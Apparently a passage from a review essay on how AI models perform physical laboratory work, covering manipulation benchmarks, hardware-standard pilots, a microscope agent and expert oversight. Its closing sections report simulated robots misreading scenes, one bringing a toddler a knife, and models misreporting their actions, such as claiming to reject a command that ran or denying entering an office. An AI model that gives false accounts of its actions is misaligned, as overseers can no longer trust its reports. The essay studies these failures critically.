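Gao and colleagues then gave the models two levels of help. At the first level, a model could select any pixel and get the true three-dimensional position of the surface there. Software also outlined objects and planned paths around obstacles, using the simulator's record of where everything was. The second level added routines for locating, grasping, carrying, placing, pressing, pushing and sliding, which the researchers had extracted from successful runs by the GPT and Claude models. Only the four weaker models received these routines. The table covers the 30 experiments with a definite answer.

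| Model | Native control | True depth and planned paths | Handling routines as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.3% | 53.3% | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.0% | 46.7% | Not tested |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 28.3% | 30.0% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10.0% | 13.3% | 40.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3.3% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 3.3% | 13.3% |

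Giving the models true depth and planned paths raised any one model's success rate by at most 10 points. With about 60 runs per model at each level, a single model's gain, or lack of one, could be due to chance. The average across all seven models is a firmer estimate. It rose from 19.3% to 24.3%, and the 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from about −1 to 11 points. Dividing the old average by the new one implies that the models already had adequate positions and paths in about 79% of the attempts they could otherwise complete.

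One reason may be that native control already provides three cameras with known positions, so a model can write code to triangulate. Depth maps also made almost no difference to the robot arm in *Claude plays robotics*. However, measuring the distance to a chosen point helped every model in those tests, whereas a similar tool helped little here.

The largest effect came from a different experiment, in which the researchers did some of the work and left the rest to the model. It used five tasks, one from each discipline, covering the spring, the specific heat of a material, the focal length of a lens, an unknown resistor and the titration of a strong acid.

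| Work left to the model | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Acting and reading, with the method supplied | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Choosing the method and reading, with every operation executed | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Reading, with the method supplied and every operation executed | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Calculation only, on 27 experiments | 96% | 96% | 100% |

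Gao and colleagues had the models carry out the operations with commands that move a part to a named place, press a control or slide a holder along its rail. Any physically possible command succeeds, but the model still has to decide what to do, look through the cameras and put everything back.

Each percentage in the first four rows appears to come from ten runs. Across the three models, executing the operations raised the number of successes from 2 to 24 out of 30, an increase that can't plausibly be due to chance. Astra had both of the original successes, on the spring. With the operations executed, all three models succeeded in every run on the spring, the resistor and the titration.

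The six remaining failures had other causes. Four were in the lens experiment, where DeepSeek's and Kimi's models used an out-of-focus image or misread a position on the rail. Two were in the specific heat experiment, where answers missed the 1% tolerance because the models hadn't corrected for heat escaping to the room, an error of experimental method that better handling would not have prevented.

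Giving the models the method didn't help, but this is weak evidence that they already knew the right one, because DeepSeek's and Kimi's models almost never got far enough for a better plan to matter. The third row is stronger evidence, since the models chose their own methods there and mostly succeeded.

Adding the method to the executed operations lowered the number of successes from 24 to 19. Gao and colleagues think the models followed the written steps without checking the state of the bench. In one failure, the model read a pointer before the tray had stopped moving, and in another it misread an ammeter by a factor of ten. The explanation is plausible, but a drop of five in 30 runs could be due to chance.

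In the last row, the model received the reference program's readings as text, so it didn't have to decide what to measure and only had to calculate the answer. Six models did this correctly in 96% to 100% of the experiments, compared with 0% to 48% on the same experiments under native control. The models know enough physics to use good data but have trouble obtaining it.

### Contact errors and spatial errors

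Gao and colleagues conclude that contact-rich manipulation, where success depends on touch and force, is the main limit on acting, rather than three-dimensional perception or path planning. They base this on two experiments, in which true depth had a small effect and executed operations had a large one, but neither experiment isolates the effect of contact.

True depth gives the positions of points on visible surfaces. The model still needs spatial reasoning to infer a part's centre and the shape of its hidden side, choose an angle for the gripper and decide exactly where the part should end up. With the executed operations, the model only had to name a part and its destination, so it didn't have to do this reasoning or handle the grip. The rise from 2 successes to 24 therefore measures the effect of relieving the model of the whole job of moving objects.

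The researchers also traced each failed run to its first decisive error, the earliest uncorrected mistake that made success impossible. Depending on the model, errors in acting accounted for 62% to 80% of failures, and errors in observing for 8% to 23%. For the four weakest models, contact errors alone, including slipping grasps, toppled parts and missed keys, accounted for 45% to 62% of failures.

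For the top three, contact accounted for only 19% to 28% of failures. Their other acting errors, collisions and parts set down in the wrong place, accounted for at least 34%, which is the lowest share for all acting errors minus the highest contact share. An arm can collide with something because the model misjudged where its elbow would pass. A part can end up out of place because the model misjudged or forgot the right position, though it can also shift as the gripper opens.

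So the errors that remain for the strongest models could be largely spatial, but true depth and planned paths helped these three models less than that would suggest. Collisions and misplaced parts ended at least a fifth of all their runs, yet the aids raised their success rates over the 35 experiments by only 3 to 10 points. Planned paths should prevent most collisions, so either most of these errors were misplaced parts, or many of the runs that avoided these errors then failed at a later step.

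The two kinds of error are also hard to separate in practice. *Pipette* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined simulated attempts by trained robot policies to stand a centrifuge tube on an electronic balance. If the gripper approaches from slightly the wrong position, a finger pushes the tube over before the grip closes. This looks like a failed grasp, but it began as a positioning error. If the gripper releases the tube at the wrong angle, the tube ends up outside the target area even though the grasp was good.

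The handling routines raised the weaker models' success rates by 10 to 27 points compared with giving them true depth alone, with no change to the gripper, the cameras or the physics. Those models evidently lacked a dependable way to approach and hold an object, much of which a few lines of code could supply. One of the routines locates objects, so the gain reflects help with spatial work as well as with contact.

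The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that measuring depth is not the main obstacle on these benches. As with the test suggested for the puzzle piece, a better test of the wider conclusion would be to supply the exact position and angle of the hand for each grip and release and count how many runs still failed.

### Searching for the best result

The tasks in the five open-ended experiments are to build a strong bridge, get a high yield from a chemical reaction, make a device that damps a vibration, make an electronic filter, and aim a laser beam into an optical fibre. The textbook design usually falls short because the apparatus has hidden flaws, such as knobs with some play in them. A model has to build something, measure it and try to improve it, and every trial uses up simulated time.

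Opus 5.5 succeeded in 30% of these runs, and on average its results were 55% as good as the best known. Gao and colleagues calculated that textbook designs, built perfectly and without any experiments, would also average 55% but would meet the threshold for success in only 6% of cases. Every successful run departed from the textbook.

In 80% of all runs, the model measured at most one design. The researchers treat this as a lack of experimental rigour, but the handling problem may explain most of it. In 66% of runs, the model never measured a design of its own because it had failed to seat a block, mount a lens or place a weight. Stopping early is clearer evidence of poor rigour. Of the unsuccessful runs that the model ended, 51% had more than a third of the budget left.

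Models also lost track of what they had built. In 43% of the runs with a submission, the model misstated the configuration it had left on the bench.

### Laboratory tests that supply the procedure

In earlier laboratory benchmarks, the robot receives instructions and is scored on whether it completes the steps. *AutoBio* and *Pipette* simulate biology laboratories, and *DexBioLab* (2026) adds flames, vapour and bubbles, which change what the robot sees as it works. The results below come from policies trained to control a robot arm. They show which laboratory movements are hard for those policies, but don't measure the spatial reasoning of general-purpose models.

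*LabUtopia* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested two policies in a simulated laboratory. The policies completed most single actions, such as stirring or pressing a button, 65% to 100% of the time, but nearly always failed at longer procedures. The better policy completed the first step of a seven-step beaker-cleaning task in 99.3% of runs and all seven steps in 1.6%.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LabDex*, used a real robot arm with a multi-fingered hand. The best policy they tested, π0.5, averaged 57% on 26 single skills, with 50 attempts at each.

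| Skill | Success rate of π0.5 |
|---|---|
| Placing an object it already holds | 92% |
| Shaking | 88% |
| Pouring | 66% |
| Picking up | 46% |
| Stirring | 46% |
| Inserting | 30% |
| Pressing a switch | 12% |

Placing a held object on an open surface was easy, but grasping and inserting objects were hard. This pattern favours Gao and colleagues' emphasis on contact, although inserting an object also requires an accurate position and angle. Tang and colleagues suggest that pressing went badly because the hand had no sense of touch.

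Some failures did not involve contact. The policy always picked up a 200 ml beaker when it stood alone, but never when a similar 100 ml beaker was nearby. The researchers attribute the failures to trouble recognising and selecting the target.

None of the three policies completed the hardest test, a seven-step procedure for adding salt to a flask. Most runs failed at the first step, picking up a funnel, and nearly all the others failed at putting the funnel into the neck of the flask. When these two steps were tested separately, π0.5 picked up the funnel in 88% of runs and put it on the flask in 20%. If the steps were independent, it would complete both in about 18% of runs, but it did so in 10% of runs when the two were tested together and in 2% of runs of the full procedure.

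Multiplying the rates for separate steps gives too high a figure for the whole job here, whereas it gave too low a figure in Robots' Last Exam. This may be because Tang and colleagues replayed the earlier movements before each separate attempt at placing the funnel, so the robot started with the funnel already well placed in its hand. In a continuous run, the robot has to work with whatever grip it has just made, and a funnel that sits slightly crooked in its fingers reaches the flask at the wrong angle.

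## Reports from working laboratories

Benchmarks measure how often a model succeeds at tasks designed as tests. A report from a working laboratory describes an attempt to get a result from the laboratory's own apparatus, usually at one installation and often without a count of failed attempts. It can show that something happened, and it often explains a failure in more detail than a benchmark does, but it can't show how often the same thing would happen elsewhere, partly because people choose which cases to write up.

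Even a report that an experiment succeeded may need correcting. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, originally reported 40 successes. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a 2026 correction upheld 36 successes out of 57 targets and marked the other four reported successes as inconclusive. The robot had carried out those four syntheses, but the measurements did not establish what the products were.

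Most of the accounts below come from people with a stake in the system. QuEra sells quantum computers, Anthropic published the accounts of laboratories that tried its standard, and the academics built the software they tested. This makes their reports of failure more convincing than their reports of success.

It also matters whether the model had to work out where anything was or engineers had already fixed every position.

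### What the Model Hardware Standard does

Laboratory instruments from different makers rarely share a programming interface, so connecting them can take specialists weeks or months. Anthropic began developing the Model Hardware Standard with the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute, to shorten that work. Under the standard, each device has a driver, software that translates between the device and a computer. Every driver offers the same basic commands for reading and writing values, and announces its device on the network in a common format.

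The driver also contains notes in which laboratory staff describe, in ordinary language, facts that aren't in the code, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver uses these notes to produce a reference file listing what the device can measure, what a user can adjust and which safety limits the driver enforces. A model can read this file before operating a device it has never encountered. The model can then send commands one at a time or combine them in a program.

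If the file for a heater sets a limit of 60 °C and the model sends a command for 90 °C, the driver should reject it, whatever the model's reasoning. Such a limit works well for temperature. It helps less with a robot arm that stays within its permitted range but is heading for a bottle somebody left on the bench, because the danger depends on where the bottle is.

The standard only works with devices that have a programmable interface, so an instrument with only knobs can't use it until its maker adds such an interface. *Model Hardware Standard*, by the technology company noze, points out that a common laboratory interface called SiLA 2 has existed since 2018. The new element is a description written for a model to read. When noze checked on 29 August 2026, Anthropic had not yet published the specification or a written security model, so outsiders couldn't examine how the limits work.

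### QuEra's laser

QuEra's quantum computers use lasers to control individual atoms, and each laser must stay at an exact frequency. When a laser loses that frequency, the machine stops. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes how the company asked Claude to automate the recovery on a test system worth about $700,000.

Recovering the laser is difficult because it can settle at several stable wavelengths, known as modes. A knock may push it into the wrong mode, where it still looks properly locked. Returning the control to its old setting doesn't bring the laser back to the right mode. The operator has to sweep a coarse control past the point where the laser jumps, ease off in time to catch the right mode, and then compare the wavelength with an absolute reference. An expert needs 5 to 10 minutes to do this, and at night may have to drive to the laboratory first.

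noze describes how the agent worked. Four fresh instances of Claude took different roles: one proposed an improvement, one wrote it into the program, one ran the program on the laser, and one read the log and decided what to change. They repeated this hundreds of times overnight. The result was a decision tree that reads the instruments first and adjusts only the controls that matter for the fault at hand.

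QuEra then tested the finished program on seven kinds of disturbance, 100 times each, without giving it the type of disturbance. It recovered the laser in 695 of 700 trials, or 99.3%, which Anthropic also reports. The 95% confidence interval is 98.3% to 99.8%, so this is one of the few case reports with enough trials to support a success rate. That rate applies to faults that people induced on one test system. The laser also changed modes by itself 43 times during the pilot, and the program recovered it every time, but 43 recoveries in a row are still compatible with a true rate as low as 92%.

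The comparison with earlier software is less reliable. According to noze, which summarises the partners' accounts, QuEra's hand-written script worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt. QuEra's article describes the script but does not give its success rate. noze also says the script took several months to write, whereas QuEra says two to three weeks. noze does not give the number of attempts behind the 58% or the mix of faults, so the 41-point difference may not come from equal tests. A large improvement is still plausible, because the old script could handle only the failures its programmers had listed.

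Recovering the laser involved almost no spatial reasoning, because Claude worked from readings of wavelength and signal strength and nothing had to move across a bench. The pilot did test physical reasoning, with mixed results. noze reports that Claude couldn't diagnose faults in the hardware itself, because it had access to the apparatus only through programs. QuEra's laser specialist, Evgeny Ostroumov, stopped Claude more than once from pursuing ideas that looked right but were wrong.

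In a press release, QuEra (2026) stresses that the system now recovers without a specialist on site. This is true of the finished program, but during development engineers set the scope, reviewed every step and decided what would count as success. The program's most useful safeguard may be that it checks its own results. In all five failed trials, which QuEra attributes to a condition of the test rig, it correctly did not report success.

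Claude's second job was to reduce the noise in the lock by adjusting 12 settings that affect one another. QuEra reports that noise fell by a factor of five. The unattended lock dropped 1.6 times an hour before tuning and did not drop at all in a test of about 19 hours afterwards. On the measure the agent was optimising, noze reports a tenfold reduction, from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts.

An agent can improve the number it is watching while making something else worse, so QuEra also measured the noise with an instrument not used in the tuning. Claude's settings matched those of an experienced specialist over most of the range and removed a resonance near 220 kHz that the specialist's settings had left. The instruments people normally watch while tuning don't show that resonance. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a laboratory, however autonomous, won't detect a failure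 that nobody measures.

### Why the agent writes a program and then leaves

The program that relocks QuEra's laser doesn't call Claude. Across the pilots, noze found the same pattern, in which the agent mainly produced something fixed that laboratories could reuse.

Speed is one reason, as it was with robots. The feedback that holds QuEra's laser responds in microseconds. Anthropic recommends code for jobs that run for a long time or happen faster than the model can reason.

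It is also easier to test the reliability of a fixed program. The program follows the same rules every time, so 700 trials are good evidence of how it will perform in the next one under the same conditions. A model that makes a new decision at each step may respond differently to the same readings, and a new version of the model would need new trials.

However, a program covers only the conditions its author allowed for. Claude allowed for many more than QuEra's engineers had, but its list is still finite. This matters most where positions change. If a model measures the position of a tube rack and writes the coordinates into a program, the program will work until someone moves the rack, and then fail at every tube. Writing a program moves the spatial reasoning into a single set-up stage, where a person can check it, but somebody has to notice when the set-up is out of date.

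QuEra's tuning procedure is an exception, since it still uses Claude as it runs. The company plans to turn it into a standalone program as well.

### Bubbles and a rotated plate

Researchers at Genentech used the standard to automate the BCA assay, which measures the total protein in a sample. Automating it requires a liquid handler, a robot arm and a plate reader. noze reports that Claude had to find the best pipetting speed for water and for a solution of the protein bovine serum albumin by matching transfers an expert made on the same plate.

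Claude settled on drawing up liquid at about 140 microlitres a second for water and 10 for the protein solution. Genentech's automation experts considered both values reasonable, although the remaining error was about 11 times as large for the protein solution as for water. Claude also recovered without help when the machine failed to pick up a pipette tip or to detect liquid.

Claude stopped making progress when the liquid foamed, a problem Anthropic cites in its warning. Bubbles change the volume that the pipette draws up, interfere with the sensor that finds the liquid's surface, and distort the final optical reading. Claude made the foam worse by retrying in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid. After the researchers explained the cause and told it to use a clean well and mix less, it followed that advice for the rest of the run. The laboratory then saved the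 lesson as a reusable instruction.

The researchers gave Claude the diagnosis and the remedy together, so we can't tell which of them it lacked. Claude might have known that a fresh well would help if it had known there were bubbles. A report from Tetsuwan Scientific, a laboratory automation company, makes that possibility worth testing. A camera detected bubbles in a tube held by a robot arm. The system looked for other devices on the network and sent staff a message proposing to spin the tube gently in a centrifuge, which is a sensible way to remove bubbles. The system already had the diagnosis when it proposed this remedy. But the liquids, the software and perhaps the model were different from those in Claude's case, and each report describes only one episode.

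Neither case tested whether the model could locate a well. A liquid handler already stores the position of every well on a standard plate, so the model can refer to each well by name.

Carnegie Mellon University's pilot came closer to testing spatial reasoning. Its researchers connected a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras through three computers with incompatible interfaces. According to noze, writing the drivers and coordination software took about eight hours, compared with several weeks for a typical vendor's installation. The plate reader had only an on-screen control panel, so its driver presumably had to work through the screen.

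The researchers then created six faults on purpose:

- a missing plate
- a rotated plate
- a plate reader that was busy
- a disconnected camera
- a device that didn't respond
- an active emergency stop

The system blocked all six before any device moved. Detecting the last four takes only a status signal, but the first two depend on an object's position and orientation. A rotated plate is a serious fault because the machine may not detect it. A 96-well plate has rows A to H and columns 1 to 12. After half a turn, the well in row A, column 1 sits where row H, column 12 should be, and the remaining wells are swapped with their opposites in the same way. The liquid handler would fill the plate without reporting an error, and the laboratory would assign each result to the wrong sample.

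noze credits the driver's enforced limits with stopping the faults, so this is better evidence about the safeguards than about the model's understanding of the scene. Six faults are also a small sample. The summary gives no count of false alarms, and a system that refused every command would have blocked all six too.

The same laboratory measured how the effect of a substance changes with its concentration. The agent's first run started at 200 micrograms per millilitre, which was too strong for the plate reader to measure properly, and the resulting curve fitted poorly. The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration and repeated the experiment on a new plate without asking anyone. This correction required experimental judgement but no estimate of position. Anthropic and noze both report that experiments ran about three times as fast as before.

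The other pilots mostly involve connecting equipment. At Janelia, Virginie Ruetten used seven programs from different makers to run a microscope, and had to start them in a fixed order. The standard replaced them with a single shared record of every device's state, and adding a camera now takes minutes instead of days. At the University of Washington, Zihao Song connected six instruments in under a week. Song's system passes plates from a robot arm to a liquid handler without collisions, a task where geometry matters, but neither Anthropic nor noze reports how many transfers it made or who set the positions.

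Tetsuwan used 9,143 measured dispenses to predict how precisely its machine would deliver liquid, and its predictions beat the manufacturer's specification in 31 of 45 runs. noze reports a p-value of about 0.001, the probability of doing at least that well by luck. If the predictions did worse than the specification in the other 14 runs, a standard two-sided sign test gives about 0.016. The smaller figure could be right if several of those runs were ties. The improvement in accuracy, about 12% on average, came from fitting measurements.

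### Protocols and recipes written as text

AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, leaves even less spatial work to the model. A chemist describes an experiment in ordinary language, and the system turns this into instructions for a liquid handler called Big Kahuna. In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) divided the planning among several agents. One clarifies the request, one calculates amounts, one assigns chemicals to vials, and others set the heating and stirring and put the steps in order. Further prompts check the draft instructions for mistakes.

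Ordinary code with fixed rules, rather than the language model, translates the finished steps into the final machine file, because Panapitiya and colleagues found that models can make mistakes in long hardware files. A person reviews the steps before the robot runs them. The model has to keep track of what each vial holds, but the machine already has each vial's position.

The researchers compared the generated procedures with correct ones written by people, using a score called F1:

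F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

AutoLabs had an F1 score above 0.89 on difficult experiments with several plates. F1 combines precision, the share of generated steps that are right, and recall, the share of required steps that appear. If a procedure needs 20 steps and the system writes 20, of which 18 are right, its F1 score is 0.9. AutoLabs's procedures were close to the expert's, but one wrong step can still ruin an experiment. Using models that reasoned before answering reduced errors in chemical amounts by more than 85% on complex tasks, a larger effect than any other design choice.

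These results come from two old models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, and mainly concern planning. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the physical robot fully executed two of the five test experiments.

Human help improved AutoLabs' procedures only when the person knew the equipment. AutoLabs did much better with an expert systems engineer than it did alone, but when non-experts answered its questions, it did worse than when it made its own assumptions. Even the expert missed some errors, including caps assigned to the wrong plate and a delay that disabled a timed experiment.

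Google's researchers gave a model more scientific freedom. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Deep Think to adapt recipes for growing thin semiconductor films to a particular laboratory's equipment, which took the model minutes. The laboratory then grew single-layer films of molybdenum disulphide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulphide, each at the first attempt.

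Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%, and to judge Gemini's contribution fairly, we would need to know how often an experienced grower succeeds on the first attempt with the same equipment. Still, a wrong recipe could easily have produced no film, so the result is evidence of useful chemical and physical knowledge.

In a second project, Google's Co-Scientist, a group of agents based on Gemini, worked with a partly automated reactor. Co-Scientist chose safer starting chemicals for making an MXene, a layered material that contains a metal and carbon or nitrogen. The reactor produced a layered solid with important similarities to the intended structure, but the researchers need further experiments to confirm how its atoms are arranged. As with A-Lab, carrying out the synthesis did not by itself identify the product.

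Growing these materials depends on quantities such as temperature and time, which a model can give as text. Someone else had already built the reactor and fixed its geometry. Schmidgall and colleagues also had Co-Scientist predict, from only a few images, how colonies of engineered bacteria would spread at different doses of a chemical. Its predictions matched unpublished measurements, so it can't have memorised them. That task involves shapes and how they change, but it is very different from guiding a hand to a dish.

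### A microscope whose tip nobody can see

Positions mattered much more in an experiment at Boston College. A scanning tunnelling microscope maps a surface by moving a sharp metal tip across it, so close that electrons jump the gap. The picture depends on the last few atoms of the tip. If the tip ends in two points, every feature appears twice. Researchers repair a bad tip by tapping it against the sample or applying a voltage pulse. They can't see those atoms directly, so they judge the repair from the next picture.

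In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote a harness that connects AI agents to a scanning tunneling microscope. The agent could read a setting, change it at once or gradually, or start a named action. After each change, the harness returned the relevant measurements and images. An expert first taught the agent the procedures and corrected its mistakes, and the agent saved what it learned as notes.

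This job doesn't suit a fixed script, because the same action can have opposite effects. In one run, Claude Opus 5 twice applied a 5-volt pulse for one millisecond. The first split the tip into several points and the second sharpened it, so the agent had to check the result of each pulse before deciding what to do next.

Cheng and colleagues deliberately ruined the tip, gave the agent a written task, and sent it no further messages. GPT-5.6 Sol finished in 71 minutes. It interrupted one scan and pulled the tip back when the partial picture showed something sticking up towards it. Later it found debris where it expected a clean area and moved further away. In this run, the model's spatial reasoning was good enough to read a picture of the surface and avoid an obstacle.

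An expert checked the result, and the researchers also calculated a score. A regular grid of atoms produces bright peaks in the Fourier transform of a picture, which shows how strongly each repeating pattern is present. The score is

BraggZ = (average height of four peaks − typical background) / spread of the background

It rose from 20.7 to 295.4. Claude Opus 5 also completed the job, with a different tip, in 116 minutes of active operation and finished with a score of 79.5. There is no pass mark, and the expert accepted both tips. Two unaided successes show that these models can do the task, but they are far too few to estimate a success rate.

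The unexpected conditions are more informative. Some happened by accident, and the researchers created others.

| Condition | What the agent did | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bent tip, kept secret | Suspected a second point on the tip | Took over the repair | Neither got a clear picture of the atoms |
| No clean surface within reach | Suggested replacing or reshaping the tip | Turned the sample holder 120 degrees by hand | The agent finished 29 minutes later |
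| Jammed positioning motor, not disclosed | Assumed the tip had left the crystal, and ordered longer moves | Revealed the jam and raised the motor's voltage | The agent finished |
| Jammed motor, disclosed to Claude Opus 5 | Made short moves and checked each one | Nothing further | The agent finished |
| Jammed motor, disclosed to GPT-5.4 mini | Ordered moves of up to 3,000 steps | Sent one message to resume | The agent failed |

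The clearest spatial error came during the undisclosed jam, when the agent treated the number of steps it had ordered as the distance travelled. It eventually recognised that the two could differ, but it didn't identify the jam. HumanCLAW's models made a similar mistake when they kept ordering the body forward while it was stuck against furniture.

Pictures could have shown how little the tip was moving. After the operator told the agent about the jam and raised the voltage, the agent ordered another 6,000 steps. The researchers later compared the positions of the same impurities in pictures from before and after, and found that the tip had moved only about 6.5 nanometres in that direction. A simple program could compare pictures this way after every move and warn the agent when the distance was too small.

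The bent tip is weaker evidence against the agent. The operator had bent the tip and could see the bend under an ordinary microscope before loading it, while the agent had only scans and current readings. The agent did notice that the current rose sharply over a smooth area, which didn't fit ordinary debris. But the operator couldn't get a clear picture with that tip either, and the readings may not have been enough for anyone to identify a bend.

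Hardware also limited the agent. The sample holder has no motor, so the agent couldn't have turned it even with a perfect diagnosis. After the holder was turned, the agent needed only one gentle tap of the tip and no voltage pulses, which suggests that the tip had been nearly ready and the surface was the main problem. In the case of the jam, the software did have the necessary control, but the researchers had disabled it for safety.

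People therefore had three advantages that have little to do with reasoning: they had seen the tip outside the microscope, they could touch the apparatus, and they were allowed to change the voltage. Cheng and colleagues argue that instruments built for agents need more sensors and controls, since a standard such as Anthropic's can expose only the ones an instrument already has. But information isn't always enough. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 mini received the same warning about the jam, and only Claude adapted its moves. Each model had only one run, so chance may have played a part.

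### A coding agent at the biology bench

*WetRobo* tests spatial reasoning most directly, because the software is not given the objects' positions in advance. Oikawa, Endo and colleagues (2026) assembled a kit with a robot arm, cameras, control software, written rules and 15 recorded demonstrations of each task. They gave it to OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, with instructions as short as "Lift the bottle cap." Codex had to write the programs that located the object and moved the arm.

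In a laboratory the researchers call Lab Y, the agent found the bottle's white cap by its colour and its position above the magenta liquid. A depth camera measured the distance. The agent also had to work out how a movement of the arm would appear in each picture, so it made three small test movements, one along each axis, and measured the shifts.

A simplified example with two axes shows how this works. Suppose moving the gripper 5 mm along x shifts its image 10 pixels to the right, and moving it 5 mm along y shifts the image 2 pixels to the right and 8 down. For small movements of x and y millimetres, the shift in pixels is then

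right = 2x + 0.4y
down = 1.6y

The agent uses test movements to measure how moving the arm shifts the gripper in the camera image. If the gripper appears 12 pixels too far left and 8 pixels too low, it must move 12 pixels right and 8 pixels up in the image. Solving the equations from the test movements gives x = 7 mm and y = −5 mm. The agent doesn't need to know the camera's position or direction, so this method avoids the conversion between reference frames that can go wrong when someone knocks a camera. It works only near the place where the agent made the test movements.

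Even with these measurements, the first three grasps missed. The gripper had looked ready in the pictures, but its jaws closed above or beside the cap. The agent detected the misses because the jaws closed as far as they do when empty and met no more resistance than usual. After the agent turned the arm and lined it up again, the jaws stopped early on the next try and met at least five times as much resistance. The agent then loosened the cap with three twists.

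The first successful grasp took 49 minutes and 23 million tokens in Lab Y. In Lab X, which had a different gripper and different cameras, it took 62 minutes and 41 million tokens. People in Lab X had helped with the geometry by placing a printed marker of known size beside the bottle.

Oikawa and colleagues also trained the robot policy π0.5 on 25 demonstrations from Lab X. The policy removed the cap there but failed in Lab Y. This supports using coding agents in laboratories that differ from one another, though in this comparison the agent had time to adapt on site and the policy had no training data from Lab Y.

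Opening an incubator door was harder. In Lab X, the agent lined up the gripper using a small red label on the door but repeatedly lost its grip on the handle. It had been judging the door's angle partly from shadows. When it instead measured the angle by fitting a plane to the depth readings, its approach improved and it eventually opened the door. Repeating the task then took three and a half minutes because the agent could reuse its programs.

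GPT-5.6 Sol could build its own measuring tools, check whether they worked and replace a misleading cue with a better one, so it did not need to judge every distance by eye. That is a more useful spatial skill than scoring high on questions about pictures. But it took many attempts, and a missed grasp does more damage to an open flask of cells than to a closed bottle.

In Lab Y, the agent never opened the incubator. It found the alignment from the head camera unreliable, stopped before touching the door and returned the arm to its starting position. Oikawa and colleagues describe the agent as successful on all three tasks, which is true if success in one laboratory is enough. If each laboratory is counted separately, the agent succeeded in four of five adaptations, and the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 28% to 99%. The researchers' success rates for the cap come from repeated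 runs after the agent had solved the task in that laboratory, so they don't measure how often it would succeed in a new laboratory.

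## What expert oversight adds in the laboratory, and when it could be reduced

In the working laboratories, people stepped in to explain why samples were foaming, to stop Claude from pursuing a wrong idea about a laser, and to turn a microscope's sample holder by hand. Expert oversight covers several different jobs, and a laboratory may be able to give up one while it still needs another.

| The expert's job | Failures it catches | Example |
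|---|---|---|
| Setting physical limits beforehand | Commands that are dangerous whatever the reason for them | A driver rejects any heater setting above 60 °C |
| Noticing what no sensor reports | Conditions missing from the model's data | Foam in a well, or a bent microscope tip |
| Recognising that an approach has failed | Repeated attempts at something that can't work | Retrying in the same foaming well |
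| Judging whether a result is real | A completed procedure with an unproven conclusion | Four of the 40 materials A-Lab first reported |
| Stopping the device | Harm from a movement already under way | A robot dog heading for a glass door |

An expert can set limits before a run and judge most results after it. The other three jobs cost more because someone has to be present during the run, or at least have a good camera view and a working stop button.

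Careful experimental design can move some expert oversight to the end of the run. If a plate goes into the machine the wrong way round, a known sample in one corner well will reveal the mistake because its reading will appear in the opposite corner. The laboratory still loses the plate, but it avoids drawing a wrong conclusion from it.

### How a misread scene becomes unsafe behaviour

In December 2026, Bhamidipaty and colleagues reported how the five latest generally available Claude models behaved in six everyday scenarios. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless when the researchers described the scenarios in text, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same scenarios, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

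The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often a household robot would do this. The contrast with the text version is more informative. Models that behave well when they read about a situation presumably have the relevant safety rules, but they can apply them only to the scene as they understand it.

The same thing could happen in a laboratory. Suppose a robot arm has to move an open bottle of ethanol to a clear part of a bench where a burner is lit.

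1. The model misjudges depth and places the burner 40 cm from the chosen spot, when the real gap is 5 cm.
2. It checks its plan against a rule that keeps flammable liquids at least 30 cm from a flame, and the plan passes.
3. The arm carries out the movement exactly.
4. The ethanol ends up 5 cm from the flame.

The model tried to follow the rule, so more training in refusing dangerous requests wouldn't have helped. Someone at the bench could have seen the problem while the arm was moving, and a sensor that measured the gap independently could also have detected it.

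*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) distinguishes bad reasoning from bad action. A robot may plan something it shouldn't do at all, or it may plan sensibly but cause harm in carrying out the plan, such as by crushing a bag of chips when it picks the bag up too forcefully. The ethanol example is the second kind of failure, because the robot's movement caused harm even though its plan was sensible.

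A robot's actions can also contradict the model's account of them. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that direct humanoid robots, GPT-4o-mini wrote that it had rejected a movement command while the movement ran at the requested speed. In 62 of 100 runs of Bhamidipaty and colleagues' simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. Misreading the building may have led the robot into the office, but the denial is a failure of honesty. An expert who relies on the model's reports would miss both kinds of false report, so oversight requires a separate record of what the robot did.

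### What scientists want from an assistant

*Beyond the Desk* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people who do hands-on scientific work in fields such as neuroscience, nuclear fusion, biochemistry and primate research. All had heard of AI tools, and five used them daily, but mostly for programming, planning and writing. The interviews revealed three barriers to using AI in physical work.

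The most common concern was how serious a mistake could be. One neuroscientist's laboratory spends about six months acquiring and training rats and three months building the devices that record their brain activity. Surgery to implant a device usually takes eight hours, and one error can kill the rat. A fusion scientist may get only ten chances to make a measurement, and a delay affects everyone who depends on the data.

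The second barrier was that some workplaces restrict what people can bring in. One fusion laboratory bans phones, laptops and even paper notebooks because of contamination. The neuroscientist keeps wireless devices out of the experiment room because their signals can interfere with the electrodes. An assistant that needs a camera and a network connection would face the same restrictions, however good its spatial reasoning.

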